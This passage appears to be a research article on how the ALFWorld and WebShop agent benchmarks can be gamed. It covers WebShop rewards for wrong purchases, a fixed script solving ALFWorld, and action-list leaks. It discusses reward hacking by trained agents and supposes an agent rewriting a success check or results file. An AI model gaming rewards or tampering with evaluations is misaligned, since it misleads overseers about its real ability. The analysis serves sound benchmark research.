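# Exploitable agent benchmarks: how ALFWorld and WebShop can be gamed, and what that does to measured capability and safety

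## What ALFWorld and WebShop are and how they score an agent

ALFWorld and WebShop are two simulated environments in which researchers train and compare language-model agents. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores in a text game. It reads a description of a room and issues commands such as "open drawer 5" to complete tasks such as putting a clean bowl in a cabinet. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online store's catalogue of real products for one that fits a short written request. A program scores every attempt in both environments, so researchers can run thousands of attempts cheaply and report the results as one or two percentages.

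Both benchmarks can give high scores to agents that lack the broad abilities readers often infer from those scores, such as searching an unfamiliar place or matching a product to a description. WebShop gives partial reward for products the user did not ask for, and a fixed search routine can complete ALFWorld's tasks. This matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose a training method or to judge how capable or safe an agent is.

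In this field, an agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step it reads an observation, which is text describing its surroundings, and chooses an action, which is a command the environment can carry out. The environment then changes and returns the next observation. An episode is one attempt at one task, and it ends with success, a purchase or the step limit. The reward is a number that grades the attempt. Reinforcement learning is training that uses this number to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The success check is the program that decides whether an episode counts as solved, and the success rate is the share of episodes that pass it.

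### ALFWorld

ALFWorld combines two older projects, ALFRED and TextWorld. ALFRED is a benchmark of household tasks in a 3D simulator, where an agent sees camera images and moves by small physical actions such as stepping forward or turning left. TextWorld is an engine for building text-based games, in which the player reads descriptions of the game's state and types commands. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextWorld* that such games are partially observable, because the text on the screen does not convey everything about the underlying state. For example, a player standing in front of a closed fridge does not know what is inside.

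*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) connects text games to ALFRED's three-dimensional scenes by describing each scene in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for stating which facts hold and which actions change them. The state of a game is a set of such facts. If the player stands at a closed microwave with a mug inside, the set records where the player and the mug are, that the microwave is closed and that it can be opened. The command to open the microwave replaces "closed" with "open" and changes nothing else. A text generator then fills in a sentence template that suits the new state. Because the text game and the three-dimensional scene share this description, a plan that works in one has a counterpart in the other.

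One of ALFWorld's test tasks is "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, trace a run that completes it in ten steps. The game opens with the task and a list of the room's furniture and appliances, which the literature calls receptacles, but does not reveal where the bowl is. The player finds no bowl at cabinet 6 or cabinet 5, then finds bowl 1 at cabinet 4. It takes the bowl, cleans it and places it in a cabinet. In the sample games that Shridhar and colleagues print, the command that fulfils the goal brings up the message "You won!" and the episode ends.

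An agent in ALFWorld has a small set of commands. It can go to a receptacle, open or close it, take or put down an object, switch on a lamp, heat, cool or clean something, examine something, or check what it is carrying. Several commands cover a series of physical movements in the simulator. For example, "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" is a single step in the text game. If a command fails or changes nothing, the game returns only "Nothing happens", whether the agent misspelled an object, named one that is not there, or tried something impossible in the current state.

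That silence caused problems from the start. Shridhar and colleagues found that their agent, BUTLER, tended to repeat the same failed command. They added a procedure that tries other wordings after a failure. Without it, BUTLER's success rate on one of the two test sets fell from 40% to 19%.

Many current set-ups make the task easier by giving the agent an admissible-action list, which contains every command valid at that moment. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prints a typical prompt, which contains the task, the number of steps so far, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation and the admissible-action list. The prompt asks the model to reason first and then choose one action from the list. Shridhar and colleagues tried training with such a list in 2020 but gave it up because their agents quickly overfitted. The agents fitted the training games without learning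 what objects are for or what an action requires, and they solved no tasks when moved to the three-dimensional simulator.

ALFWorld has six types of task and three sets of games:

| Task type | What the agent has to do | Training games | Seen games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Find an object and put it in a given place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | Find an object and switch on a lamp while holding it | 308 | 13 | 18 |
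| Clean and place | Find an object, wash it at a sink or basin, put it in place | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | Find an object, heat it in a microwave, put it in place | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool and place | Find an object, cool it in a fridge, put it in place | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Find two objects of one kind and put both in the same place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

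The games take place in 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The 140 seen games use rooms from the training set and familiar combinations of task, object and destination, but the number and placement of objects differ. The 134 unseen games use rooms that no training game contains, with different receptacles and layouts. Shridhar and colleagues meant the seen games to test generalisation to situations much like those in training, and the unseen games to test generalisation beyond them.

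Success in ALFWorld is all or nothing, as in its parent benchmark, ALFRED. *ALFRED* (2019) defines task success as 1 if the positions and states of the objects meet the goal conditions at the end of the action sequence, and 0 otherwise, so how the agent found the objects doesn't affect the result. ALFRED also measures the fraction of goal conditions that hold at the end. The task "put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions, and an agent that puts a cold potato there meets one of them. Papers that train agents on the text games usually don't use this measure. *G-Skill* (2026), for instance, gives an agent 50 steps, a positive reward only for completing the goal, and a small penalty for invalid actions.

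Shridhar and colleagues used the text games to test whether an agent that learns abstract plans in language, where practice takes fewer resources, can then carry out tasks in a visual world it has not encountered. Their main results therefore concern the move from text to simulator. They made the problem harder by giving the agent only the goal, without the step-by-step instructions that come with ALFRED. Versions of BUTLER chosen for their results in the text games solved 40% of the seen games and 35% of the unseen ones, but only 19% and 10% in the simulator, where they had to work from camera images. Papers on language models that use ALFWorld now mostly report success on the text games alone, which covers the easier half of what it was built to test.

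### WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from a different complaint, that existing environments for language agents either used artificial language or needed human feedback, which made them expensive to expand. An online store offered plenty of real text, and a program can grade a purchase.

WebShop contains 1,181,436 products collected from amazon.com, in fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food, with their titles, descriptions, prices and buying options. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, wrote 12,087 instructions for it. For each instruction, a worker saw one product with its category, attributes and options, and wrote a request that should lead a shopping assistant to it. The requests average about 16 words and name some qualities of the product, a maximum price and usually an option such as size or colour. The original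 split has 10,587 instructions for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing.

The WebShop store has four types of page. The search page has a search bar, and the agent's only possible action there is to enter a query. The results page lists up to 50 products, ten at a time. The item page describes one product and has its options and the "Buy" button, and the item-detail page has more text about the product. On these three pages, the agent chooses among the buttons shown. Choosing "Buy" ends the episode, so the agent cannot undo a purchase.

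WebShop's search engine matches the words of the query against the words in the product text and always returns the same results for the same query. When Yao and colleagues entered the full instruction as the query, the intended product appeared among the first ten results nearly a third of the time. More than half the time it was not among the 50 results, so a good shopper has to reword the instruction.

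In one example from the WebShop paper, a human participant was told to buy white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that were easy to install. They first searched for white shades with the measurements written out in words, opened a product, and went back. They then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades", since product pages tend to abbreviate measurements, opened another product, chose the 66-by-66 size and the white blackout version, and bought it. The episode took eight actions and earned the full reward.

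WebShop gives each episode a reward from 0 to 1. The task score is the average reward across episodes times 100, so it includes partial credit. The success rate is the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1. An agent can earn the full reward with a different product from the one the worker was shown. If the request is for a red shirt, for example, many red shirts can qualify.

Yao and colleagues designed WebShop to test several skills: writing and revising search queries, exploring a site sensibly, understanding untidy product text, and remembering earlier items well enough to compare them or go back. They also wanted to develop agents for real websites, so they tried their agents on Amazon and eBay with 100 test instructions and no further training, and scored the results by hand. Their agent with reinforcement learning chose a fully correct product in 25% of cases on Amazon and 21%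 on eBay, close to its 28.7% in the simulated store. This is some evidence that WebShop scores carried over to real shopping for the agents of 2022. It does not necessarily extend to later agents, which have been trained much more intensively on WebShop itself.

### Their place in research in late 2026

Both benchmarks are old by the field's standards but still in constant use. Chen and Chen describe ALFWorld as "the principal yardstick" for recent work on training open language models as interactive agents. Papers from November 2026 use both benchmarks for quite different problems. *SuffiCE* (2026) is about shortening an agent's record of its past, *EvoDisco* (2026) is about agents that store strategies in a memory, and *G-Skill* is about the skills an agent builds up during reinforcement learning.

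Scores on both benchmarks have risen a lot. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that starts the agent close to the goal and moves the starting point back as the agent improves, and compares it with other methods on ALFWorld and WebShop. In the paper's table, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, solves 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 7.8% of WebShop tasks before any such training, and 96.1% and 82.6% after training with this method. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024, solves 48.0% and 23.7% in the same table without training on the tasks. *Pushing the Error Frontier* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.0% on WebShop for a model with four billion parameters, and 93.6% on ALFWorld's seen games and 91.8% on the unseen ones.

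By comparison, the best agent of 2022 succeeded on 29% of WebShop's test instructions and human experts on 59.6%. The small models' higher scores show that they shop better than people only if the tasks were the same in both cases and the success check measures what shoppers care about. Comparisons between training methods also need care, because Du and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from two earlier papers, a common way to save computing time. A gap between two rows of their table reflects the methods only as far as the set-ups match.

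### Four kinds of distortion

A reported score can mislead in four ways, which are easy to confuse partly because people use words like "gaming" or "cheating" for all of them. More than one can affect the same score, but they have different causes and remedies.

A score can reward the wrong outcome. Yao and colleagues trained an agent with reinforcement learning. On the instruction about blackout shades, it searched once, with one of the measurements wrong, then opened a product and bought it without choosing a size. It received a reward of 0.2. The user would have had to return the shades, yet the purchase raised the agent's task score. The success rate is stricter and counts this episode as a failure. An agent that learns to collect such rewards instead of doing the task is reward hacking, because it raises the measured reward without doing what the designers intended. The scoring rule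 is at fault, so fixing the problem has to start with changing that rule.

An agent can also reach a correct outcome by a shortcut, which is a way to pass the success check without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. The ten-step run with the bowl is an example. Chen and Chen produced it with a short script that uses no language model. The script visits receptacles in a fixed order and checks at each stop only whether the target is there. The success check was correct, because the bowl was clean and in a cabinet, but the result does not prove that the script understood the room or kept track of what its actions did. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues concluded that memorising sequences of actions was not a workable strategy, because an agent that acted without any visual or textual feedback solved none of the tasks in the simulator. The script needs only slightly more information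 than that agent had. A better check on the final state of the room would not expose the script, because a fixed routine and a flexible search can leave the room in the same state.

Sometimes two papers run different tasks under the same name. *SuffiCE* tests agents on 500 WebShop instructions with a limit of 20 steps, while *EvoDisco* uses 200 instructions and a limit of 15. One human participant in the original WebShop study needed 17 actions to find and buy a hand-painted pillow cover that matched the request exactly. The same actions would succeed under the 20-step limit but exceed the 15-step one. Each paper may be sound on its own terms, but it is a mistake to compare their percentages directly. A full description of the set-up is enough to prevent this.

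The last kind is deliberate tampering with the evaluation. An agent with access to the computer that runs its test could rewrite the success check so that every episode passes, or alter the results file. The score would then no longer measure how well the agent performs the tasks. In their ordinary form, ALFWorld and WebShop give an agent no command for this. ALFWorld's actions concern rooms and household objects, and WebShop's are search queries and buttons on a shopping page. The defence is to block the agent's access to the evaluation. An agent that buys the wrong shades or follows a fixed route around a kitchen has not tampered with the evaluation, and that behaviour alone is not evidence that it would if it could.

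## How WebShop's reward pays for the wrong product

In WebShop, an agent receives its whole reward when it clicks "Buy". A program calculates the reward by comparing the purchase with a record that the agent never sees. The record lists the attributes, options and maximum price in the user's request, based on the product that a crowd worker was looking at while writing it. Attributes are short phrases about a product's qualities, such as "waterproof". Yao and colleagues drew them from a pool of 670 phrases, which they built by collecting word pairs typical of each product category and removing those that made no sense to a human reader.

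### The reward formula

The program calculates the reward as follows:

reward = type score × (matched attributes + matched options + price point) ÷ (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

The price score is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit, and 0 otherwise. The type score ranges from 0 to 1 and lowers the reward when the agent buys a different kind of product. All the other requirements count equally, and a purchase can fail any of them and still earn reward for the rest.

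One request that Yao and colleagues use as an illustration is for black and blue sneakers that suit rainy weather and have soft soles, for less than $90. The record for it has two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole") and one option (the colour). Suppose the user also wants a size 9, which makes two options. There are then five points to earn. If the type score is 1, different purchases earn these rewards:

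| Purchase | Attributes | Options | Price | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right shoe and colour, wrong size | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Right shoe and options, over the price limit | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right shoe, no colour or size chosen | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cheap sneaker with none of the requested features | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

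An agent that ignores both options still earns three fifths of the full reward, although the user may well receive shoes that don't fit. The share is higher when a request has more attributes and fewer options. With three attributes and one option, an agent that ignores the option earns 0.8. Only the purchase in the first row counts towards the success rate, but all five purchases raise the task score.

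Logs of individual WebShop purchases, which list each part of the reward, contain many cases where the agent bought the wrong product and still earned part of the reward. One user wanted a high-quality salon chair in grey. The agent chose no colour and missed one of three attributes, but earned 0.6. Another user wanted a desktop computer for less than $910. The agent bought one for $949.99 and earned 0.75. A third wanted red popcorn boxes for a baby shower, and the agent bought striped popcorn buckets that matched neither the attribute nor the option on record. It still earned a third of the full reward because the buckets were within the price limit and the type score was 1. An agent could earn that third knowing only the kind of product requested and a rough price.

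### The product-type rule

Yao and colleagues included the type score because very different products can share attributes and options. Their example is butter and plant-based meat, which may both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in packs of two. The program compares the nouns in the titles of the purchased and intended products and makes two checks on whether the products belong to the same category.

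The formula in the paper's appendix appears to contain a mistake. It assigns a type score of 0.5 when the title overlap is above 0.2 and both category checks succeed. Read literally, this would halve the reward for the closest matches. An agent that bought exactly the intended product could never earn more than 0.5, which contradicts the paper's own definition of success. Rewards logged from the environment follow a more sensible rule:

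| Title overlap | Category checks | Type score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any result | 0 |
| Below 0.1 | Any result | 0.1 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.2 | Both fail | 0.5 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.2 | At least one succeeds | 1 |
| Above 0.2 | Any result | 1 |

In practice, the rule is therefore lenient, because the category checks make no difference once slightly more than a fifth of the nouns overlap. In one logged episode, a user asked for a universal remote control with batteries included. The agent bought a set of six LED under-cabinet kitchen lights whose title mentioned the included remote control and batteries. The title overlap was 0.23, so the type score was 1 even though both category checks failed. The record contained one attribute and no options, and the price was within the limit. The agent earned the full reward of 1.

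This case matters more than those with partial credit because it counts as a success. The success rate excludes the 0.6 purchase, but it can still include products that the user would send back. Sellers on online marketplaces often fill product titles with search terms, which makes accidental overlaps more likely.

### Loose matching and missing details

Attributes and options are hard to match because the same quality can have several names. *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a master's thesis by one of WebShop's creators, says the original reward required exact matches for both. By this account, an attribute or option that appears only elsewhere in the product's description earns no credit. If a shopper asks for the "organic" option, a product with "organic" in its title earns no credit for that option unless the page offers that word as an option.

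The logged rewards are more lenient than this, at least for options. One user asked for black ankle-strap flats in a size 9 wide. The agent chose "aa03-black" and "9", and the program counted both options as matched. A plain 9 may not fit someone with wide feet. The purchase earned 0.75, and the only point it lost was for an attribute.

Details missing from the record have no effect on the reward. Another user wanted a large summer blouse with a round neck and short sleeves. The agent bought a top described in its title as V-neck and earned the full reward. Comparing the listed attributes and options more strictly would not help if the neckline is not among them. Someone would have to compare the original request with the record and add the missing details to the record.

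### When buying early pays

Partial credit also affects when an agent should stop searching. Suppose an agent has found a product that would score 0.6. If it keeps searching, it either finds a full match, which scores 1, with probability q, or ends with nothing, perhaps because it reaches the step limit. The expected reward for continuing is q, so an agent that maximises its reward should continue only if q is greater than 0.6. At q = 0.5, it should buy the flawed product, even though continuing to search would be better for the user.

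A binary reward would give 1 for a full match and 0 for anything else. The flawed product would then earn nothing, so the agent would do better to keep searching whenever it had any chance of finding a full match.

The choice in WebShop is usually less stark, because an agent can go back and buy the first product. Suppose an agent that keeps searching finds a full match with probability q, ends with nothing with probability L, and otherwise buys the first product. Its expected reward from continuing is q + 0.6 × (1 − q − L), which is greater than 0.6 if q is more than 1.5 times L. An agent that can always return to the first product should continue searching. An agent with a 20% risk of ending with nothing should continue only if its chance of finding a full match is above 30%. Tight step limits and a poor memory for earlier pages raise that risk, which makes an early purchase more attractive.

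Discounting can also favor buying the flawed product. Yao and colleagues' reinforcement learning method includes a discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, for example, a full reward ten steps later is worth just under 0.6 now. Even an agent that was certain to find a full match would then do slightly better by buying the flawed product. Under a binary reward, discounting would encourage the agent to find a full match quickly but would never make the flawed purchase worthwhile.

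These calculations explain why an agent might settle for a product too soon, but not why it would skip the right options when they are on the page. In the sneaker example, each correct click adds 0.2 to the reward, which is easily worth one step of delay. An agent that skips such options probably does so partly because it has not learned to recognise them.

### What agents earned in practice

Yao and colleagues tested a simple rule, with no learning, that enters the whole request into the search bar, opens the first result and buys it without choosing any options. The rule gets a task score of 45.6 and a success rate of 9.6%. Its attribute score, the percentage of requested attributes that its purchases match, is 66.6, close to the 69.3 of an agent that learned by imitating human shoppers. The rule scores this well mostly because the search engine matches words in the request to products.

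Subtracting the success rate from the task score gives the points that came from imperfect purchases, because each success earns a reward of exactly 1.

| Buyer | Task score | Success rate (%) | Points from imperfect purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 45.6 | 9.6 | 36.0 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1 | 30.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7 | 33.7 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6 | 22.5 |

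Almost four fifths of the rule's task score comes from purchases that don't fully meet the request. Its task score is more than half that of the human experts, but its success rate is less than a sixth of theirs, so a reader who sees only the task scores would greatly underestimate the difference. These results are for the full catalogue of over a million products, whereas the code that Yao and colleagues released loads only 1,000 by default.

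The second trained agent started as a copy of the first, then practised in the environment through reinforcement learning that used this reward directly. Its task score rose by 2.5 points while its success rate fell slightly, so the entire gain came from partial credit. Its attribute, type and price scores all improved, but its option score, the percentage of requested options that it chose correctly, fell from 45.2 to 38.9.

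Episodes also became shorter, from an average of 9.4 steps to 4.8. Any purchase takes at least three actions: a search, a click on a product and a click on "Buy". That leaves fewer than two, on average, for choosing options, reading descriptions and comparing products. On the request for a hand-painted pillow cover, the agent used the minimum of three actions, bought the wrong cover and earned 0.25. A person took 17 actions on the same request. Human experts visited 11.3 pages on average, and one visited 114.

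The tendency to buy quickly with fewer correct options carried over to trials on real shopping sites. On Amazon, the agent trained with reinforcement learning had a higher task score than the imitation agent (65.9 against 61.5), but a lower option score (47.0 against 53.7) and a success rate two points lower. On eBay, its task score was again higher and its option score lower (39.5 against 52.3), while the two agents succeeded equally often.

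Yang reports a spread of about 1.9 points in task score and 2.4 points in success rate across repeated training runs of the imitation agent. The 2.5-point gain in task score is not much larger than that spread, and the 0.4-point fall in success rate could easily be chance. The changes in option score and episode length are more convincing because they are larger and consistent with each other.

The cause is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the agent "greedy" and suggested extra rewards for exploration. Given the early-purchase calculation, another remedy would be to stop rewarding partial matches. Yao and colleagues did not report training the same agent on a binary reward, so we can't tell from their results how much of the behaviour came from partial credit and how much from discounting or difficulty in recognising options. A binary reward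 would also give an agent little information about how to improve if few of its early attempts succeeded, which is the usual reason for giving partial credit.

Researchers still use expected reward to compare agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how well a new agent would perform from records of other agents' episodes, without running the new one. It defines an agent's value as its expected discounted reward and includes WebShop among its test environments. On this measure, an agent that quickly buys nearly correct products can rank above one that finds the right product more often, and an accurate estimate would reproduce that ranking. The two agents of 2022 already differed in this way, since the one with the higher task score had the slightly lower success rate.

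### Correct purchases that lose credit

WebShop's reward can also be too strict. In one logged episode, a user asked for light blue women's shoes in size 10.5 with memory foam. The agent bought walking shoes that matched the attribute, both options and the price. It earned 0.5 because the shoes' title shared few nouns with the target product's title and both category checks failed. Another user asked for a yellow travel-sized bag and received a set of yellow toiletry bags for travel. The title overlap was 0.08, which reduced the type score to 0.1 and the reward to 0.07.

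WebShop's creators checked the reward against their own judgement. According to Yang, they took 100 episodes by average crowd workers and 100 by expert ones, and rescored the purchases by hand. They used the same formula but gave credit for synonyms and similar wording. For example, a purchase earned the point if the record listed "lightweight" and the product description contained "easy carry". They did not look at the automatic rewards until they had finished.

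| | Average workers, automatic | Average workers, manual | Experts, automatic | Experts, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute score | 71.7 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 88.2 |
| Option score | 50.5 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 66.8 |
| Overall task score | 74.9 | 76.3 | 81.5 | 89.9 |

The automatic reward was lower than the manual score by 8.4 points for the experts' purchases and 1.4 points for the average workers'. In every episode, the manual score was at least as high as the automatic one. The correlation between the two scores was 0.86 for average workers and 0.77 for experts. Yang concludes that the automatic reward is a reasonably close lower bound on actual performance.

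That conclusion holds for the human purchases in the sample, but it is weak evidence about agents trained to maximise the reward. The manual scorers kept the formula, including its partial credit. Someone who bought the right shoe without choosing a colour or size would get 0.6 from both the program and the scorers. The check therefore tested how well the program recognises matching words, not whether a purchase that scores 0.6 is any use to the user.

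The sample also contained few purchases that would reveal the opposite error. The experts had perfect type and price scores under both methods, so their episodes included no case where the program might have accepted the wrong kind of product. All the workers had also passed a trial that required an average reward above 0.75. They were trying to satisfy a request and had little opportunity to discover which unsuitable products the program scores too highly.

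An agent in reinforcement learning makes thousands of purchases, so it has far more opportunity to find the reward's mistakes. If the program gives full reward for LED lights with a remote control, training makes that kind of purchase more likely, even if no human shopper would choose it. A reward can therefore agree closely with human judgement on purchases made by people and still be wrong about the purchases that training favours. A useful check would be to sample highly rewarded purchases from the trained agent and ask people whether they would keep the product.

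Yang also describes a revised reward, V2, which recognises synonyms and similar wording and searches all the information about a product. It raises the experts' automatic score from 81.5 to 87.7, close to the 89.9 they received from manual scoring. *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment* presents the same revision as a way to make the reward more faithful to human evaluation. Across the 200 human episodes, V2 never gave a higher score than the manual scorers did.

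V2 denies credit to fewer good purchases but keeps the formula's structure, so a buyer who ignores two of five requirements still earns 0.6. More generous matching also gives an agent more ways to earn undeserved credit. Yang notes that the synonym search lacks context and may not distinguish "blue" as a colour from "blue" as an emotion. Such errors did not inflate any score in the human sample, but that sample has the same limits for V2 as for the original reward.

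### How much of the difficulty lies in choosing

Yao and colleagues built a "choice oracle" to find out whether agents fail mainly at searching or at choosing. The oracle is a program with access to the hidden reward, which no real agent has. Given a search query, it tries every combination of options for every product in the results and buys the one with the highest reward. One episode takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

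With the full request as its query, the oracle succeeds 85.4% of the time. The simple rule uses the same query and succeeds 9.6% of the time, so the difference comes entirely from what each does with the results. Better queries add little. The oracle succeeds 84.2% of the time with queries written by the trained agent's language model, 85.6% with the human experts' first queries and 87.8% with their last ones. The experts succeeded far less often than the oracle did with their queries, so they often missed a purchase that would have earned full reward.

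Yang's thesis also contains a lower set of results, in which the oracle succeeds 52.6% of the time with the full request and 61.0% with the experts' last queries. In the accompanying description, the oracle tries all available options and takes more than a hundred steps per episode, but there is no mention of combinations of options. This version probably searched less thoroughly. Its results still support the conclusion that choosing is harder than searching, since perfect choosing adds 43 points to the rule's success rate and the better query adds about 8.

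WebShop therefore mostly tests whether an agent can recognise a suitable product in a list of 50 and set its options correctly. Rewriting search queries, one of the skills Yao and colleagues wanted to test, affects the reward much less. An agent could greatly improve its success rate without getting better at searching.

The oracle earned full reward on 85.4% of requests, but searching with the full request brings up the intended product less than half the time. The oracle must therefore have earned full reward with a different product on more than a third of requests. Many of these substitutes may be just as good as the original, as with two similar red shirts. Others may be poor matches like the LED lights, because the oracle selects products only by reward and can't distinguish good substitutes from bad ones.

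## How a fixed routine solves ALFWorld

ALFWorld's success check avoids the faults of WebShop's reward, but it doesn't show how much an agent has to notice and understand to pass. Chen and Chen investigated this with Patrol, the script that put the bowl away in ten steps. It solves all 134 unseen games and 138 of the 140 seen ones.

### The routine

Patrol relies on a table of frequencies from the training games, which shows how often each type of object lay in each type of receptacle. In a new game, the script works as follows:

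1. Rank the receptacles in the room by how often their type held the target object in training.
2. Go to the next receptacle in the ranking and open it if it is closed.
3. Check whether the target is there. If not, go back to step 2.
4. If it is, take it and carry out a fixed sequence of commands for that type of task.

In the bowl task, the script goes to the cabinets first because of the frequency table. Eight of its ten commands are three trips to cabinets, picking up the bowl, going to the sink, washing the bowl, going to the destination and putting the bowl down. The other two presumably opened closed cabinets.

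Chen and Chen describe this as reading one fact per stop, but the script also needs the names of the receptacles, the state of the one in front of it (open or closed), and the object's number, because the command must name "bowl 1" and not just a bowl. Still, it never revises its plan or checks whether a command worked.

They also call ALFWorld solvable "open-loop", a control engineering term for a controller that carries out a plan without measuring the results. The term fits the second half of a run well, because once the script has found the object, nothing the game prints changes what the script does. It fits the search less well, because the game's output at each stop determines whether the script keeps searching.

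### Comparison with the benchmark's own expert

ALFWorld comes with a hand-coded expert, a program that produces demonstrations for training. It divides a task into subgoals and works through them in order. The expert solves fewer games than Patrol, even though, unlike Patrol, it can read the game's internal record of which facts are true.

| Policy | Seen games solved | Average steps | Unseen games solved | Average steps |
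|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld's expert | 83.6% | not reported | 90.3% | not reported |
| Patrol, reading the observation | 98.6% | 11.4 | 100% | 9.7 |
| Patrol, reading only the admissible-action list | 97.1% | 11.9 | 100% | 9.7 |

A separate count produced nearly the same scores for the expert. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, gave the expert 60 steps instead of 50, and it solved 122 unseen games and 116 seen ones. Chen and Chen's percentages correspond to 121 unseen and 117 seen.

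Yang and colleagues also report that the expert searches using a table, supplied with ALFWorld, of where each type of object is usually found. Since the expert also has a ranking of likely places, having one cannot by itself explain Patrol's higher score. The comparison mainly shows that the expert is a poor upper limit, because a trained agent that solves 92% of the unseen games does better than the expert but still worse than a short script.

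Patrol failed two games, both of them seen games, and ran out of steps in each. In one, the target was a ladle on the dining table, which the frequency table ranked behind 27 cabinets. Visiting and opening 27 closed cabinets would take 54 commands, and an episode allows 50. In the other, the player was at a drawer that shares its location with a desk, where the remaining CDs lay. The command "go to desk 1" returned "Nothing happens" because the player was already there. An agent that understood the situation would have examined the desk, but the script never did.

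The step limit is generous in most rooms. *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) prints the commands available in one ALFWorld kitchen, which show 24 receptacles. Fourteen of these are cabinets, drawers and appliances that open. An agent could visit all 24 in any order and open all 14 in 38 steps. It would have 12 steps left to finish the task, and even a cleaning task needs only five once the object is in view.

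The frequency table clearly saves steps, but it may not be what gets the script to 100%, because ALFWorld's success rate is the same whether the script finds a bowl at the first stop or the twentieth. Chen and Chen report no version of Patrol that visits receptacles in random order, so their scores don't show how much comes from knowing where things usually are and how much from looking everywhere.

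### What the action list gives away

The game engine works out the list of admissible actions from its internal record of the room. The command to take a bowl from a cabinet is valid, and appears in the list, if and only if the player is at the cabinet and the bowl is in it, within reach.

*Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* includes a kitchen example in which the player is looking for a knife and has just opened drawer 2, which is empty. An agent could work this out from the command list without reading the observation. Of the 27 commands, 23 are trips to other receptacles. The list includes "close drawer 2", so drawer 2 must be open. It has no command for going to drawer 2, so the player must already be there. It also has no command for putting anything down, so the player's hands are empty, and no "take" command, so the drawer has no knife.

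In the bowl task, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears in the list exactly when the observation shows the bowl. Chen and Chen therefore wrote a second version of Patrol that ignores the observation and checks the list for a command to take the target. It also solves every unseen game, in the same average number of steps. It solves 136 of the seen games, two fewer than the version that reads observations.

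While a cabinet is closed, neither the observation nor the list shows what is inside, so the agent still has to go there and open it. The list is a "leak" only in the sense that it repeats, in a form that is easier to use, what the agent was supposed to get from reading the description. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the agent used the list or the description.

The list also supplies the exact wording of each command, which helps a lot. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran the open model Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld with and without the list. Its average success rate over 64 attempts per task was 11.5% with the list and 0.02% without. After one form of training, the figures were 37.3% and 9.0%. Without the list, the model still received descriptions of the room, but it mostly failed to produce commands that the game would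 carry out. 98% of the untrained model's steps led to no action without the list, compared with 63% with it. Writing "coffee table 1" instead of "coffeetable 1" can be enough to make a command fail.

Removing the list is therefore a poor test of whether an agent reads its surroundings, because the agent also loses the vocabulary. Chen and Chen needed a change that kept the vocabulary but made the list useless for finding things.

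### False entries and failed actions

Their solution was a decoy list, which adds a command at every receptacle for taking each object of the target type, whether or not the object is there. The real commands remain, so an agent can still complete the task, but the presence of "take bowl 1" no longer shows that the bowl is there. The version of Patrol that reads observations still solves 100% of the unseen games, while the version that reads the list falls to 18.7%.

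The average episode length suggests that the list reader's 25 remaining successes under the decoy list involved almost no searching. Its episodes last 41.7 steps on average, so if all its failures ran to the 50-step limit, the successes took only five or six steps each. The shortest possible pick-and-place episode takes four commands and the shortest cleaning episode takes six. The script apparently acted on the list at the first receptacle it tried and succeeded when the object happened to be there. It never succeeded on heating tasks or tasks with two objects.

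A second test keeps the list unchanged but makes actions unreliable. Each time the agent takes, cleans or otherwise handles an object, there is a 30% chance that the action fails and the game returns its usual "Nothing happens". Patrol ignores this message, so if it fails to pick up the bowl, it still goes to the sink and tries to wash it. Its success rate on unseen games falls to 33.6%.

We would expect a fall of about this size from the number of manipulations each task needs. Pick-and-place and lamp tasks need two successful manipulations; cleaning, heating and cooling tasks need three; and two-object tasks need four. The chance that all of them work the first time is 49%, 34% and 24% respectively, or about 38% averaged over the mix of unseen games.

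With one extra rule, to repeat any command that returns "Nothing happens", Patrol again solves all the unseen games, in 11.4 steps on average instead of 9.7. On the seen games, its success rate falls to 35.0% without the rule and returns to 98.6% with it.

The repair is so small that the test is a poor measure of intelligence, but it does show a limit of the ordinary benchmark. Valid commands always work there, so an agent that notices failed actions can get the same score as one that ignores them. Robot grippers sometimes drop things, and a standard ALFWorld score doesn't measure whether an agent controlling one would notice.

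### Earlier evidence from text adventures

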